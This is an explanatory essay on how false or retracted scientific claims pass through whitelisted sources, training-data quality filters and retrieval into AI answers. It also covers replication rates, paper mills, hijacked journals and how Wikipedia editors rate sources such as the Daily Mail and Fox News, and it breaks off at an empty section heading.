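# How errors survive inside the curated sources that train and inform AI systems

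## What a curated source pipeline is

A curated source pipeline is the chain of steps that carries a published claim into the answers of an AI system whose developer favours approved sources. The open web contains a lot of rubbish, and a model that learns from it tends to repeat it, so someone chooses which sources to trust and excludes the rest or ranks it lower. The certifier is whoever makes that choice, such as a journal editor, a librarian, a company, a community of volunteers, or sometimes a ministry.

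The certifier approves a whole journal, website or database, but a user asks about one claim in it. A journal may correct or withdraw a claim, and the journal usually stays approved when this happens.

### Training and retrieval

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The computation uses a large set of numbers, often many billions, called the weights. In training, the developer runs a huge, fixed collection of text through the program, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to bring each prediction closer to the real text. Further training turns the model into one that answers questions.

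A trained model can often reproduce a finding from a paper, and occasionally a whole passage, but its weights contain no entry for that paper that an editor could mark as withdrawn. The training collection is a snapshot from one date, and whatever happens to the paper after that is not reflected in the weights until someone trains the model again.

Retrieval happens after training, when the user asks a question. Software searches for relevant documents and gives the model passages from them along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. If a journal amends a document, the next answer can change even though the model's weights have not. This is probably the best reason to prefer retrieval for information that changes.

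Retrieval doesn't always give a model fresh documents. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a setting that turns off live access and searches only cached or indexed pages. The model may also not search at all. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly on established facts and science fundamentals. Developers can make searching more or less likely, and OpenAI offers a setting that makes it compulsory. By default, a five-year-old drug trial could plausibly count as either an established fact or something that might have changed, so the user's answer could come from the model's weights or from a fresh document.

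### The five stages

1. Someone publishes a claim. In science this usually means a journal article that outside experts have reviewed.
2. A certifier approves the source in which the claim appeared.
3. A developer, or a company that supplies developers, collects documents from approved sources by downloading or licensing them.
4. The developer uses the collection to train a model, or to build a search index, which is a catalogue that lets software find the right passages quickly.
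5. A user asks a question and the model answers.

Real systems are messier than this. A product may train on one collection and search another, and live search skips most of stage three because the search provider has already done the collecting. Selection also begins before certification. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), an analysis of how flaws in the literature pass into AI research systems, cites a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. Even a perfectly run whitelist would inherit that bias, because it can only include papers that were written.

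### Where a whitelist can act

A whitelist lists the sources to include and excludes or ranks lower everything else, while a blacklist lists the sources to exclude. A graded list rates each source, and the developer decides how to use the ratings, such as by showing some sources first or attaching warnings to others. In practice, these lists differ mostly in how they treat a source nobody has examined. A strict whitelist excludes it, a blacklist lets it in, and a graded list needs a default score for it, which is also a judgement, though a less obvious one.

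A whitelist can determine what data a model is trained on. In an unusually strict example, researchers at Stanford University and the company MosaicML built BioMedLM in 2022 by training it only on abstracts and full papers from the US government's biomedical archives. General-purpose models learn from far broader collections, and their developers tend to curate by giving some sources more weight than others. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it ran the text of Wikipedia through the model about 3.4 times on average and its filtered web pages less than 0.5 times.

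Curated sources also include licensed and vetted databases. OpenEvidence, a search assistant for doctors, signed agreements in 2025 with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* to use their articles. Contracts largely determine which sources are on its whitelist. Researchers have tested whether tools that search vetted literature detect retractions.

The most literal whitelists are the allowed-domain settings of AI search tools, which limit a search to the website addresses a developer lists. OpenAI lets a developer name up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. The sample request in its guide, about the use of semaglutide in diabetes, allows five: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia,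 whose editors keep a well-known list of rated sources. The blocks look redundant, since the allowed list already excludes those sites. Anthropic accepts either kind of list but rejects a request containing both, and it lets a developer narrow an entry to one part of a site, such as its blog.

These filters work on addresses, so they can admit PubMed but cannot exclude its retracted papers. PubMed is a search service over tens of millions of records from thousands of journals, each with its own editors. A developer who allows PubMed with one line in a settings file relies on all those editors to certify papers, without seeing their decisions.

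### Correction, expression of concern, retraction

A correction fixes an error without retracting the paper. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal publishes a correction for errors of fact that someone should have recognised at the time of publication. Even an error that runs through a whole article needs only a correction if it does not change the direction or implications of the results. PubMed, which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs, files corrections as errata. NLM also counts the withdrawal of a single table or graph as an erratum, according to its *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*.

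An expression of concern is a warning, usually from an editor, that a paper may have problems. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines most large publishers follow, issued new guidance on these warnings in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that journals should publish an expression of concern when doubts are substantial and credible but the evidence does not yet settle whether to correct or retract, or when resolving a credible concern will take several months. The journal may then correct the paper, retract it or do neither, and some expressions of concern stay up permanently.

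A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from a US standards body for libraries and publishers, adopts COPE's earlier definition of retraction as a way to alert readers to content so flawed that they cannot rely on its findings. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026), the article usually stays on the publisher's website with a changed title, an explanation and often a watermark across the PDF. Publishers rarely remove the text outright. A retraction can also be reversed, and Oppenlaender's data on ten publishers include 46,087 retractions and 98 reinstatements.

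A retracted paper's findings are not always false. The grounds for retraction in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* include fabricated data and unreliable findings, but also plagiarism, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review and undisclosed conflicts of interest. A plagiarised result, for example, may be correct. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about retractions over authorship and ethics in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. When they searched the recorded reasons for terms indicating fraud or error, only about half of the citations in their analysis involved papers that matched. Some of the papers that didn't match probably had false findings too, since retraction notices can be vague.

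Retracted papers are hard to sort by cause because the reasons overlap. *Characteristics, Citation Analysis, and Altmetrics Impact of Retracted Papers in Dentistry (2001-2024)* covers 231 retracted papers, of which 73 involved fabricated or falsified data, 67 unreliable results and 58 plagiarism of an article, and one paper could fall into several of these categories. PubMed's labels don't help, because NLM does not separate retractions for honest error from those for misconduct or plagiarism.

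Many false claims also never receive a notice, so the absence of one doesn't show that a paper is correct. Under the ICMJE rules, matters of debate and evolving science are not errors, so a trial that three larger trials later contradict can remain without a notice indefinitely. Editors may also reasonably decide that an error in a paper more than ten years old does not warrant correction.

### One trial, from publication to answer

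Suppose that in March 2021 a respected journal publishes a trial of a new tablet for rheumatoid arthritis. The paper reports that the tablet halved the number of flare-ups among 400 patients. In fact, a doctor at two of the trial's hospitals made up many of the patients, and the tablet does nothing. The journal retracts the paper in March 2024.

Three years is slow but not unusual. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months, and 31% of the retracted papers took more than 36 months. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* reports a median of 948 days, a little over two and a half years, for 748 retractions involving conflicts of interest.

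At stage two, the paper enters the pipeline because its journal has a good reputation, PubMed lists it, and developers whitelist PubMed. No certifier has been careless, since reviewers rarely see raw patient records and competently fabricated data looks real.

At stage three, three companies get access to the paper in different ways. Company A copies a large body of medical literature in December 2022. Company B downloads the journal's articles in January 2024 for a database it sells to hospitals. Company C stores nothing and relies on live search restricted to PubMed and a few health agencies. At stage four, A trains a model on its copy, B builds a search index from its downloads, and C only has to turn on the search tool.

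Now a doctor asks all three systems, in June 2025, whether the tablet prevents flare-ups.

A's model runs without search and answers from its weights that the tablet halves them. B's system finds the article in its database, repeats the result and cites the paper by name. Both answers are wrong, but B's is arguably worse because it looks properly sourced. A doctor who follows the citation to the journal's website will find the retraction, but a citation is reassuring partly because it makes checking seem unnecessary.

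C has the best chance, because PubMed now labels the paper a retracted publication and links it to the notice. But the warning still has to reach the model. Chauhan points out that a system cannot discount retracted evidence if the retraction status is missing from its context, the text in front of the model when it writes. The result fields that Anthropic documents are an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and the page content. There is no field for retraction, so the warning has to appear in the title or the content. Publishers also mark retracted papers inconsistently. NISO wrote its recommendations partly because some publishers delete the old catalogue record when they should update it, and because the display of retractions varies even within a single platform.

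C's search might also turn up a 2022 review article that repeats the tablet result and that no one has retracted. According to Science Editor's summary, COPE's criteria allow a journal to retract a review whose conclusions rely on retracted work, but someone first has to notice that the review does.

If the doctor had asked in February 2024, a month before the retraction, all three systems might well have said that the tablet works, and so would a conscientious human expert who trusted the journal. The claim was false on admission, meaning that it was already wrong when it entered the pipeline, and no public record showed the error. Checking for retractions would not have helped, because there was no retraction yet. Stricter vetting of the data might have helped, as might an answer that made clear the claim rested on a single trial.

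By June 2025 the errors of A and B have become missed corrections. The journal has announced that the paper is unreliable, but the copies in use have not been updated. The correction lag is the delay between an official correction and the repair of a given copy. For B it ends when the company refreshes its database. For A it lasts at least until the next round of training, and possibly longer if the new collection still contains the unmarked paper or the many articles that cite it. The retraction changes B's failure from one of vetting to one of updating, even though B's file stays the same. A stricter whitelist would do little to fix this, since the approved journal itself issued the correction.

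If the journal had retracted the trial because the researchers never obtained patients' consent, the tablet might still work. If it did, a system that kept reporting the benefit would be repeating something true but leaving out a fact most doctors would want to know.

Missed corrections are also easier to measure than claims that were false when admitted and remain undetected. Researchers can count missed corrections by taking a list of retracted papers and checking who still relies on them. No such list exists for undetected false claims, so a count of surviving retracted papers leaves them out.

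## What approval of a source says about a single claim

The fabricated tablet trial got into all three companies' systems because its journal had a good reputation, which it had probably earned. A source rating covers a whole outlet, so it is at best an average. If 97 of every 100 claims in a journal are true, the journal deserves a high rating, but the rating doesn't identify the three false ones. Even the average is rough, since an outlet can be reliable on one topic or in one decade and poor in another.

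The claims people ask about may also be more likely to be wrong than the source's average claim. A medical journal rarely misstates the normal dose of a common drug, but the main result of a new trial is much less certain, and that result is usually what a reader wants to know.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 claims are in circulation and 20% are false. A whitelist admits 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, which gives 640 true claims and 20 false ones. About 3% of the admitted claims are false (20 out of 660), much less than the original 20%, but the whitelist also excludes 160 true claims.

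Suppose readers catch 90% of the falsehoods in unvetted material, because they are suspicious of it, but only 10% of those in vetted material, because they trust it.

| | Unvetted claims | Vetted claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | 800 | 640 |
| False | 200 | 20 |
| Share false before checking | 20% | 3.0% |
| Falsehoods that readers catch | 180 | 2 |
| Falsehoods that readers miss | 20 | 18 |
| Missed falsehoods as a share of all claims | 2.0% | 2.7% |

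The whitelist cut the share of false claims by a factor of 6.6, but readers miss 90% of the false claims in the vetted collection, against 10% in the open one. Slightly more false claims therefore get past readers of the vetted collection, because the ninefold increase in the miss rate outweighs the reduction in false claims. In general, let *p* and *q* be the shares of false claims in the open and vetted collections, and let *m* and *n* be the fractions of those false claims that readers miss, respectively. Curation reduces the share of claims that are false and missed whenever *q* × *n* is smaller than *p* × *m*.

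A modest change in either catch rate would reverse the result. The whitelist would have the lower share of missed falsehoods if readers caught just over a third of the vetted falsehoods, or fewer than about 86% of the unvetted ones. Catching 86% would be hard for anyone reading about an unfamiliar subject. The result also depends on measuring the share of missed falsehoods rather than their number. The whitelist leaves 18 and the open collection leaves 20, so someone who read everything would meet slightly fewer under the whitelist. The vetted share is higher only because the vetted collection is smaller.

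The example also assumes that readers never reject a true claim, that they ask about every claim equally often and that all falsehoods do the same harm. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the catch rate falls from 90% to 10%, a drop that combines complacency and selection. Complacency means that people check less when a source looks official. Selection means that falsehoods that have already fooled an editor tend to look true, so even vigilant readers would catch fewer of them. Only complacency results from the approval label, because selection would make vetted errors hard to spot even if nobody knew about the vetting.

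When nobody checks any claims, curated sources are clearly better, because the comparison is simply a 3% error rate against 20%. Training a model comes close to this case, since no human reads trillions of words before the model learns from them. Whitelists come out worse mainly in retrieval, when a person who might have checked an answer doesn't check it because a respected name appears beside it.

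### How approval becomes a learned filter

A developer can rate a few thousand websites by hand, but not the whole web. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a large open model, describes a starting collection of 245 billion raw pages. At this scale, developers automate approval. In the basic method, they train a classifier, a small program that learns to tell a small set of trusted text from a random sample of the web. The classifier scores every page by how closely it resembles the trusted set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages.

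*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that took 67% of its training text from one set of filtered web crawls. To filter them, Meta's researchers trained a classifier to separate pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded every page that the classifier did not label a reference. A page could get in without a Wikipedia citation if it resembled the pages that had one. Wikipedia's editors choose references partly for their reliability, but a classifier that works from a page's text can detect reliability only to the extent that reliable pages are written differently from unreliable ones.

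The mathematics makes this plain. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write down the score that an ideal classifier would give a document *x*:

score(*x*) = T(*x*) / (T(*x*) + W(*x*))

Here T(*x*) is the probability of finding the document in the trusted set and W(*x*) is the probability of finding it in the web sample. Text that is typical of the trusted set and unusual on the web scores close to one. The formula has no term for truth, so a false page and a true page get the same score if they have the same T(*x*) and W(*x*).

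These filters do improve models in the way that matters most to developers. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on more and more selective data, the models' scores on a test of school science questions generally rose, but the models did not necessarily get better at predicting the trusted text itself. The researchers' explanation is that the filter helps mainly by removing rubbish, and that what it measures as quality is closer to similarity to the trusted text in style or subject. Removing rubbish is useful, and some of it is surely false, but a fabricated trial in polished prose is not the kind of text such a filter removes.

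### What the early filters selected

The best evidence on what an early filter selected comes from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Their trusted set was books, Wikipedia and web pages that had been popular on Reddit. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, which let them compare its scores with public data on each school and its neighbourhood.

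Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, a school's average score was about one percentage point higher, and the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Articles written in the first or second person scored about five points lower.

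The team then tested the filter against fact-checkers' ratings of news outlets. The filter scored about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and the team found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores (*p* = 0.085). With more than 17,000 articles, a difference large enough to be useful should have been obvious, though the result doesn't prove that there was no difference. Because the ratings apply to outlets rather than articles, the test could not show whether the filter separates true articles from false ones within the same newspaper, though nothing about the method suggests that it would.

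A second comparison gave a similar result. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with human examiners' grades. The essay question predicted the filter's scores far better than the grades did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very well, unlike essays about travelling in a group.

### What the filters of 2025 and 2026 do

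Developers have since changed the trusted set. One widely copied filter comes from DataComp-LM, an openly documented project on training data. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its positive examples are machine-written instructions with answers and the top-voted answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, rather than text from Wikipedia or books. The filter described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, follows the same recipe and adds two collections of chatbot conversations. Both filters therefore use Reddit answers as examples of good training text, although the sample medical search in OpenAI's guide blocks Reddit.

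Encyclopedias now make up a much smaller part of at least some training mixes. Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of the LLaMA mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the main training mix for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 mix is only about four times as large, so growth in the rest of the mix explains only a little of that fall. The LLaMA team used Wikipedia in 20 languages and trained on it more than twice, while the Olmo 3 team used only English-language editions and less than one full copy of them. Many developers have also moved away from simply including or excluding text. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers, so that it could repeat the better tiers and use less of the others.

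A filter that looks for helpful answers can penalise other kinds of reliable writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the extreme cases from a DCLM-style classifier and concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat the news-article format as a sign of low quality. If so, an accurate news report could rank below a chatty, inaccurate forum answer.

The other main approach is to have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades. This lets developers ask the model about accuracy, and some do. The labelling instructions in *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of English and French models, cover factual reliability and the use of credible sources. *CORTEX* (2026) also includes factual accuracy in its scoring, and its comparison of web datasets marks DCLM and an older collection, C4, as having no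 such check. The nine dimensions in *CuraWeb* (2026) include writing, coherence, knowledge, reasoning and safety, but none is named for accuracy. Reflection AI lists about 40 signals that it first computed for each web page, such as length, repeated phrases and the share of words in capitals. None of them measures factual accuracy, although the language model that later graded its pages may have taken accuracy into account.

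Asking a model to rate a document's accuracy is much easier than measuring that accuracy. The Gaperon classifier reads at most the first 512 tokens of a document, or a few hundred words. It matched the larger model's low, medium and high labels with an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of about 75%. The larger model was also judging from the text alone, so it could flag a claim that contradicts common knowledge but could not detect that a doctor had invented half of the patients in a new trial.

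Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far presentation alone can change a score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Three filters that grade pages for educational value all scored the rewritten versions higher on average. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten documents passed a common cut-off although their originals had scored well below it. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting is noisy, and the model may have altered or clarified some of the content. Still, the experiment suggests that making false material look like an encyclopedia article is an easy way to get it past such filters.

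Part of the problem came from the grading. When students scored 100 of the documents by the same written criteria, their marks averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on a 0-to-5 scale. These documents were chosen because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Filters also differ in which pages they rate as good. Reflection AI hand-picked a small set of pages it considered clearly good or clearly bad, and measured how often a filter ranked a good page above a bad one, where random ranking would score 0.5. The DCLM filter scored 0.65, the FineWeb-Edu filter (one of those in the rewriting experiment) scored 0.52, and Reflection AI's own classifier scored 0.91. Some of that advantage would be expected because the company chose the labels, but its classifier also made training more efficient. A model trained on web text ranked by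 the DCLM filter needed about 1.35 times as much computing to do as well on general web text as one trained on text ranked by Reflection AI's classifier.

Its report also shows how much good material a crude filter can discard. Standard rules of thumb about length, symbols and repetition would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of its curated collections of mathematical, scientific and programming pages. The whitelist's loss of 20% of the true claims in the worked example looks small by comparison.

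Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, argue that the underlying mistake is to combine several qualities into one number. Their models label each document on 18 separate properties, so a developer can keep, for example, a badly written page with valuable content. This makes the choice more transparent, but someone still has to decide which properties matter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that filtering matters less as computing power grows, because larger training runs can also make use of poorer text. It says filtering should still help when computing is scarce, and warns that models trained on the unfiltered collection probably learn inaccuracies in some rare cases. A user who asks about one of those cases could still get a wrong answer.

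### How often published findings hold up

A learned filter only imitates approval, whereas editors and expert reviewers actually approve what scientific journals publish, so the journals' error rate is a better test of how reliable approval is. Nobody knows that rate directly. The closest substitute is replication, in which researchers repeat a study or test its claim on new data to see whether they get the same result.

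The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About half of the claims replicated. The New York Times (2026) quotes Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, who considered the low rate in line with earlier, smaller studies.

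The "about half" figure depends on what counts as success, and researchers disagree about that. A strict test might require a statistically significant result in the same direction, while a looser one might require only that the new estimate be compatible with the old. The SCORE team judged success by 13 methods, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The second study may have been too small to detect a real effect, or the effect may depend on a population or setting that has changed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives another reason to expect somewhat smaller effects in replications. The team replicated only positive results, which studies are more likely to report when chance has inflated the effect they measure. That inflation disappears when someone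 repeats the study, so the measured effect shrinks even if the effect is real.

If each replication has an 80% chance of confirming a true claim and a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a false one, then a 49% success rate implies that about 59% of the original claims were true. This estimate is rough because both chances are assumed, and different values would change it. A successful replication also doesn't prove that a claim is true, since the second team can repeat a flaw in the original design.

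Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the 3% in the worked example. If only half of the failures reflected false claims, about a quarter of positive findings in respectable social-science journals would be wrong. This does not make an anonymous web page a better source than a journal. Journals publish new and uncertain findings, and the settled knowledge in a textbook is presumably much more reliable. But a developer who whitelists journals admits many initial findings, and a model that reports each one as established will often be wrong.

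### The null result gap

Chauhan tries to put a number on the difference between how successful the literature looks and how successful it is. The null result gap, written Δ, is defined for the hypotheses in a body of published literature:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents the hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

Chauhan supposes that the psychology literature presents about 92% of its hypotheses as successful. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated, which leaves a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates for fields with unusually well-documented replication problems.

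The second term is the weak point because it treats "true" and "replicates" as interchangeable. The 0.56 is the gap between reported success and replication, and the gap between reported success and truth could be a good deal smaller. The 0.56 also depends on which replication figure is used. If the 92% held for the papers in SCORE, the median replication rate there would give a gap of about 0.43, and the 13 methods would give gaps from 0.17 to 0.63. All of these gaps are positive, which supports the general point, but they vary too much for the second decimal place to mean much.

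Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research widen the gap in three steps. They retrieve positive studies more readily than negative ones, they summarise mixed evidence too confidently, and automated reviewers reward confident claims. The paper gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18.

Chauhan assumed all three multipliers, basing them loosely on research in neighbouring areas, such as a finding that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of summaries. He says they do not measure any deployed system. Lower multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 still give a product of about 1.52, but this shows less robustness than it seems to, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least one. The product therefore cannot fall below one, and the formula cannot represent a system that corrects for publication bias. Some evidence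 supports the gap, while the amplification is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing.

The paper's best example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Psychologists published the original claim, many supportive experiments and review articles that treated the effect as real. A large preregistered study across many laboratories later found little support for it. An AI system that searches approved psychology journals could retrieve only the earlier papers and propose a new self-control programme based on them. Every citation would be genuine. Checking for retractions wouldn't necessarily help, because a failed replication is not in itself a reason to retract the original.

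### Paper mills and hijacked journals

Most of the errors in these replication studies probably came from honest work, but approved sources also contain papers made specifically to get past approval. A paper mill is a business that produces fake or worthless research papers and sells places on their author lists. Its customers often need publications in approved journals to graduate or win promotion, so a mill can charge more for a place in a journal once the journal is on an official list.

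Chauhan notes that paper mills can operate at scale. In the best-known case, the Wiley-owned publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 after investigations into manipulated peer review. Much of the manipulation was in special issues, which guest editors ran with less supervision. Major indexes had listed many of the journals for years. Web of Science removed 19 Hindawi titles in March 2023, but removal mainly stops an index from adding new papers and does little about the copies developers have already collected.

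The problem also seems to be growing. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every year and a half, while the whole scientific literature took about 15 years to double. The worked example assumed that a whitelist admits a fixed 10% of false claims, but there is no reason to expect that figure to stay fixed when people study what editors accept and adjust their papers accordingly.

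Hijacked journals exploit lists of approved sources. A fraudster copies the title and registration number of a real journal onto a lookalike website, then charges authors to publish there with little or no review. The researcher Anna Abalkina found that at least 67 hijacked journals had got into Scopus, one of the largest indexes of scholarly work, since 2013. In some cases Scopus had indexed the fake journal's papers under the real journal's name, and in others the real journal's entry linked to the fake website.

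A developer who builds a whitelist from such an index can approve the right journal and still collect the wrong papers. Rating the journal more strictly would not help, because the real journal did not publish those papers. Someone has to check that each paper appears in the journal's own archive, which is the work a whitelist is supposed to save.

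## How Wikipedia's editors rate sources, and the disputes over it

Most certifiers decide in private which sources to trust, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors debate this in public and archive the discussions, so anyone can trace how a source got its rating. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have summarised their conclusions in the perennial sources list, so named because the same outlets kept coming up for debate. The list is mostly neither a whitelist nor a blacklist, though outsiders often mistake it for one or the other.

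### What the list contains

Wikipedia's editors rate sources in a list with five categories. The list covered only 880 web domains when *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

| Category | What editors have concluded | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable (green) | The source has a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors | Anyone who wants to exclude it entirely needs a strong argument |
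| No consensus, or marginally reliable (yellow) | Editors disagree, or trust the source only in some circumstances | Editors judge each use separately |
| Generally unreliable (red) | The source is questionable in most cases | Editors normally look for something better, and never use it for claims about living people |
| Deprecated | A formal discussion agreed to prohibit most uses | Software may show a warning, which the editor can dismiss |
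| Blacklisted | Someone has persistently abused the source, usually by spamming links | Software blocks the edit unless that particular link has an exemption |

A source's absence from the list doesn't bar editors from citing it. According to the list's page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a missing source may be so good or so bad that nobody needed to discuss it, so editors should conclude nothing from its absence. A green rating doesn't settle whether an editor can use a particular article. The topic may lie outside the outlet's expertise, the piece may be opinion, or the claim may need a stronger source, as medical claims typically do. Even a deprecated outlet can support uncontroversial facts about itself. Only the blacklist works like a ban, because software enforces it.

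According to *What did Elon change?*, 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations went to sources in the green category, 2.9% to generally unreliable sources and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. Most of the rest presumably went to sources with no entry. A developer who tried to follow Wikipedia's judgement by using the green entries as a strict whitelist would therefore exclude about seven of every eight citations in Wikipedia itself.

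Some entries also distinguish between kinds of content on the same site, which a list of web addresses cannot do. Editors accept Amazon as a source for a book's release date but never accept its user reviews. Anyone can upload papers to Academia.edu, so editors judge each paper by where it first appeared, not by its presence on the site. A similar rule would be good for developers who whitelist PubMed.

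Editors disagree about how strictly to apply the ratings. In a 2021 argument in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365*, one editor defended removing a deprecated source by saying that better sources existed for the same claim. Another called the removal obscene, saying that "deprecated" had never meant "remove on sight".

### How a source gets its rating

Any editor can start a discussion on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum on Wikipedia, by naming a source and saying what is wrong with it. Many threads end after a few opinions. Bigger disputes go to a request for comment, a formal discussion with a set question and often a list of possible ratings. Editors argue for the option they prefer, usually for several weeks. Then an editor or a panel writes a closing statement that weighs the arguments rather than just counting votes. Only a newer request for comment can overturn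 that statement, unless it is clearly out of date, and other editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a settled question as disruption.

A source can also get onto the list with much less effort, after just two significant discussions. A noticeboard thread with the source's name in its heading normally counts as significant if two editors comment on the source's reliability. An entry based on the views of a handful of people looks much like one based on the views of hundreds. An editor complained about this on the list's talk page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*. The editor also thought the list was too long, and objected that it rates outlets nobody seriously disputes, such as the BBC, and others that nobody has discussed for five or ten years.

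Editors can also be slow to correct the ratings themselves. If nobody discusses a source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, the list marks its rating as stale, but editors generally assume the old rating still applies.

Ratings can also be mistakes. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of outlets they associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. A year later someone noticed that nobody had discussed the channel by name. Editors reversed its blacklisting and rated it "generally unreliable" instead.

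### The Daily Mail and Fox News

Editors first deprecated a source in February 2017, before the list existed, when they voted to prohibit most uses of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, citing its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Some editors objected that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. An editorial in *The Times* of London accused Wikipedia of "less a concern for accuracy than dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that the paper ran stories that weren't true. Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018.

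Wales's reply answers the charge of political motive, but not the objection from editors who thought the paper was reliable on some subjects. A better answer to them came up in the 2021 argument on the reliable sources noticeboard, which was that if a fact belongs in an encyclopedia, a more reliable outlet has probably published it too. That is convincing for major news but less so for an old interview that only the *Mail* published.

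In 2010 Wikipedia's editors decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable, since a slanted outlet can still get its facts right. In July 2020 a panel of three administrators ruled that editors no longer agreed about its reliability on politics and science. Cohen (2020), in *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source*, puts this down to the number of misleading, inaccurate and slanted reports, including Fox's coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic and its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities.

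A rating on Wikipedia is probably best described as a way of deciding which editor has to make the case. The administrators told CNN (2020) that editors who wanted to remove a Fox citation previously had to argue against it, but that editors who wanted to rely on one in a dispute now had to argue for it.

Two years later editors tried again. The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, put the length of the new discussion at 637,011 bytes, which is longer than many novels. Editors could vote to raise the website's rating, keep it, lower it or deprecate the website (transcript in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*). Those who wanted to lower the rating listed failed fact-checks and manipulated images. They also argued that volunteers should not have to "separate good Fox from bad Fox", because anyone who checks a Fox story against a better source might as well cite the better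 source.

Those who wanted to keep the rating answered that many of the errors were in headlines, which editors already treated as unreliable, or on talk shows, which the discussion did not cover. They also said that every news outlet makes mistakes and that Fox corrected some of its own. Under the existing rating, editors were already supposed to be careful with contentious claims.

The editor who closed the discussion kept Fox's rating as marginally reliable but changed the reason. Editors had failed to agree in 2020, but in 2022 they agreed that Fox did not qualify as generally reliable. Wikipedia's source list marks both outcomes in yellow. The closing editor also noted that Wikipedia's guideline gives little guidance on how accurate an outlet must be to have a "reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", so two editors could accept every error listed against Fox and still disagree about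 the rating.

Editors held another request for comment in 2023, and by June 2024 the list rated Fox generally unreliable on politics and science, but it was still unclear which Fox outlets this covered. In March 2025 an editor asked about local television stations that Fox owns. *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 472* (2025) records the reply that the 2022 decision had excluded them and the 2023 one didn't mention them. The rating probably applied to articles the stations reposted from Fox News but not to their own reporting.

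### Ratings by date and topic

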